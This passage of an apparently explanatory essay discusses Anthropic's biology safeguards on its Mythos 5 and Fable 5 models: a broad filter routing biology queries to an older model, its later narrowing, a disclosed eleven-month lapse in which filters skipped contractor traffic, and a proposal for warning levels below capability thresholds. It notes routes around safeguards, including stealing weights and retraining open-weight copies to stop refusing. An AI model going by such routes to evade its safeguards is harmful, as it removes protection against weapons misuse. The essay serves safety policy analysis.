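Mowshowitz thinks that several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental use. He also thinks that better odds of success would tempt more actors to try, so doubling the chance of success would more than double the risk. Even at Anthropic's figures, a 2% chance per decade of something much worse than Covid-19 would justify spending a lot to reduce it.

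### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold but acted almost as if the model had crossed it. The company worried that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. When it put the same model on general sale in June as Fable 5, it added new filters that redirected nearly all biology queries to an older model.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic released the model with a crude filter. The company could train one quickly, but a precise filter would take weeks or months, and it didn't want to keep the model from programmers and everyone else in the meantime. It knew that the crude filter would catch many harmless questions from biologists, and it accepted this because a single failure could be catastrophic.

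The filter caught a great many questions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. People asking about a symptom or a laboratory result could get an answer from a weaker model instead.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its own tests, the 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says it also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report how many the filter missed, so readers can't tell whether, or by how much, the update reduced protection.

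Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 continued to hand over questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Legitimate requests in these fields can be hard to tell from dangerous ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that checks only the request to isolate a toxin has little basis for distinguishing this project from a dangerous one.

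Anthropic treats Opus 5, which took over the flagged requests, as having CB-1 capabilities itself. A narrow filter, which Anthropic has used on all its recent frontier models, blocks requests for help with known weapons. The broader filter on Fable withholds the research ability Fable has beyond Opus 5's. How much this achieves depends on how far apart the two models are in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which of them scored higher changed when Anthropic updated its software, so any real difference must lie in harder research work, which developers measure least well.

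### Verified access and its limits

Anthropic verifies the identity of professional biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic had expanded the programme by the time it released Mythos 5.2 in November.

Vetting users is a better compromise than blocking everyone, since a person's employer and research record are better evidence of intent than the wording of a question. But it puts the burden on people who can't easily prove who they are. A student, or a scientist at a small institute in a poor country, may find the forms harder to complete than a large drug company would, and many researchers will probably use another company's model instead.

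Every exemption also creates another way for the safeguards to fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a failure Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology filters did not run on some traffic from outside contractors. About 50,000 people were involved, according to Mowshowitz, and the filters did not run because a label marked their traffic as internal. There is no sign that any of them wanted a weapon. The duration is more worrying than the number of conversations, because a company that overlooks a missing filter for eleven months may have overlooked others.

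Anthropic wrote in June that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the filters, for instance by stealing the model. States are among the few actors with the resources that CB-2 assumes, so the safeguards are least reliable against the actors that the threshold describes best. Anthropic did not believe, however, that such states were making this a priority.

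### Open-weight models

Filters work only while the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without any company seeing their questions. Users can also retrain their copy to stop it refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were six months and were the same in biology, anyone could download a model as capable in biology as June's Fable 5 by about December. Anthropic's block would then have delayed general access to that ability by six months, while hindering biologists from the first day.

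A delay of that length still has some value. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could use the time to screen customers better, and governments could prepare for an outbreak. The gap in biology may be wider than the overall gap if developers of open-weight models leave dangerous material out of the training data. It could equally be narrower, since users can add such material back.

In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic ranks misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks as a secondary concern, behind the use of powerful AI by authoritarian governments. Open models also complicate the judgement of a single release because they change what it should be compared with. Anthropic's risk report considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add when other developers' models are already available. Once an open model is as capable as Fable 5, blocking biology on Fable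 5 adds little protection but hinders legitimate users as much as before. A developer should then be willing to relax the old block and concentrate on its newest model, which may still have capabilities that no other developer offers.

### Warning levels below the thresholds

Anthropic treated Fable 5 cautiously but had not committed in advance to doing so. Another company, or Anthropic under stronger competitive pressure, could have concluded from the same evidence that the model was below CB-2 and released it without the extra filters. One proposal made after the June release would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to a safeguard.

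A developer needs more evidence to conclude that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold than to conclude that it hasn't. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence about the whole path from design to deployment, which the developer can't ethically test. But a single step that the model does badly, or that nobody has tested, is enough to conclude that it hasn't, and such a step will nearly always exist. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to conclude "not crossed", perhaps for several models in a row, while all the other steps become easier.

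Each warning level would cover a single step and use something a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much an expert has to correct. For example, a developer might promise to add a research filter once a plan scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or once non-specialists match specialists in two exercises in a row. Partial evidence would then be enough to trigger a response, and a developer that did nothing would have to explain why.

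Warning levels require measurements that are comparable from one model to the next, and at present many are not. Graders' estimates of working time fell from 72.5 days for Mythos 5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2, but the tasks were different. Mythos 5 would have exceeded a warning level of 30 days, while the stronger Mythos 5.2 would not. With only five or six teams in an exercise, chance could trigger a warning or hide a real change. False alarms also cause problems, as they did for biologists in June.

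Keeping one scenario the same for every model would deal with much of this, provided the developer kept it secret so that later models couldn't train on it. The levels could also start with modest safeguards, such as closer monitoring or an outside review, and require stronger evidence before blocking a whole field of science. OpenAI already has most of what it needs, including a number for each of its four Critical tests. It would only have to say what it will do when a model passes one of them.
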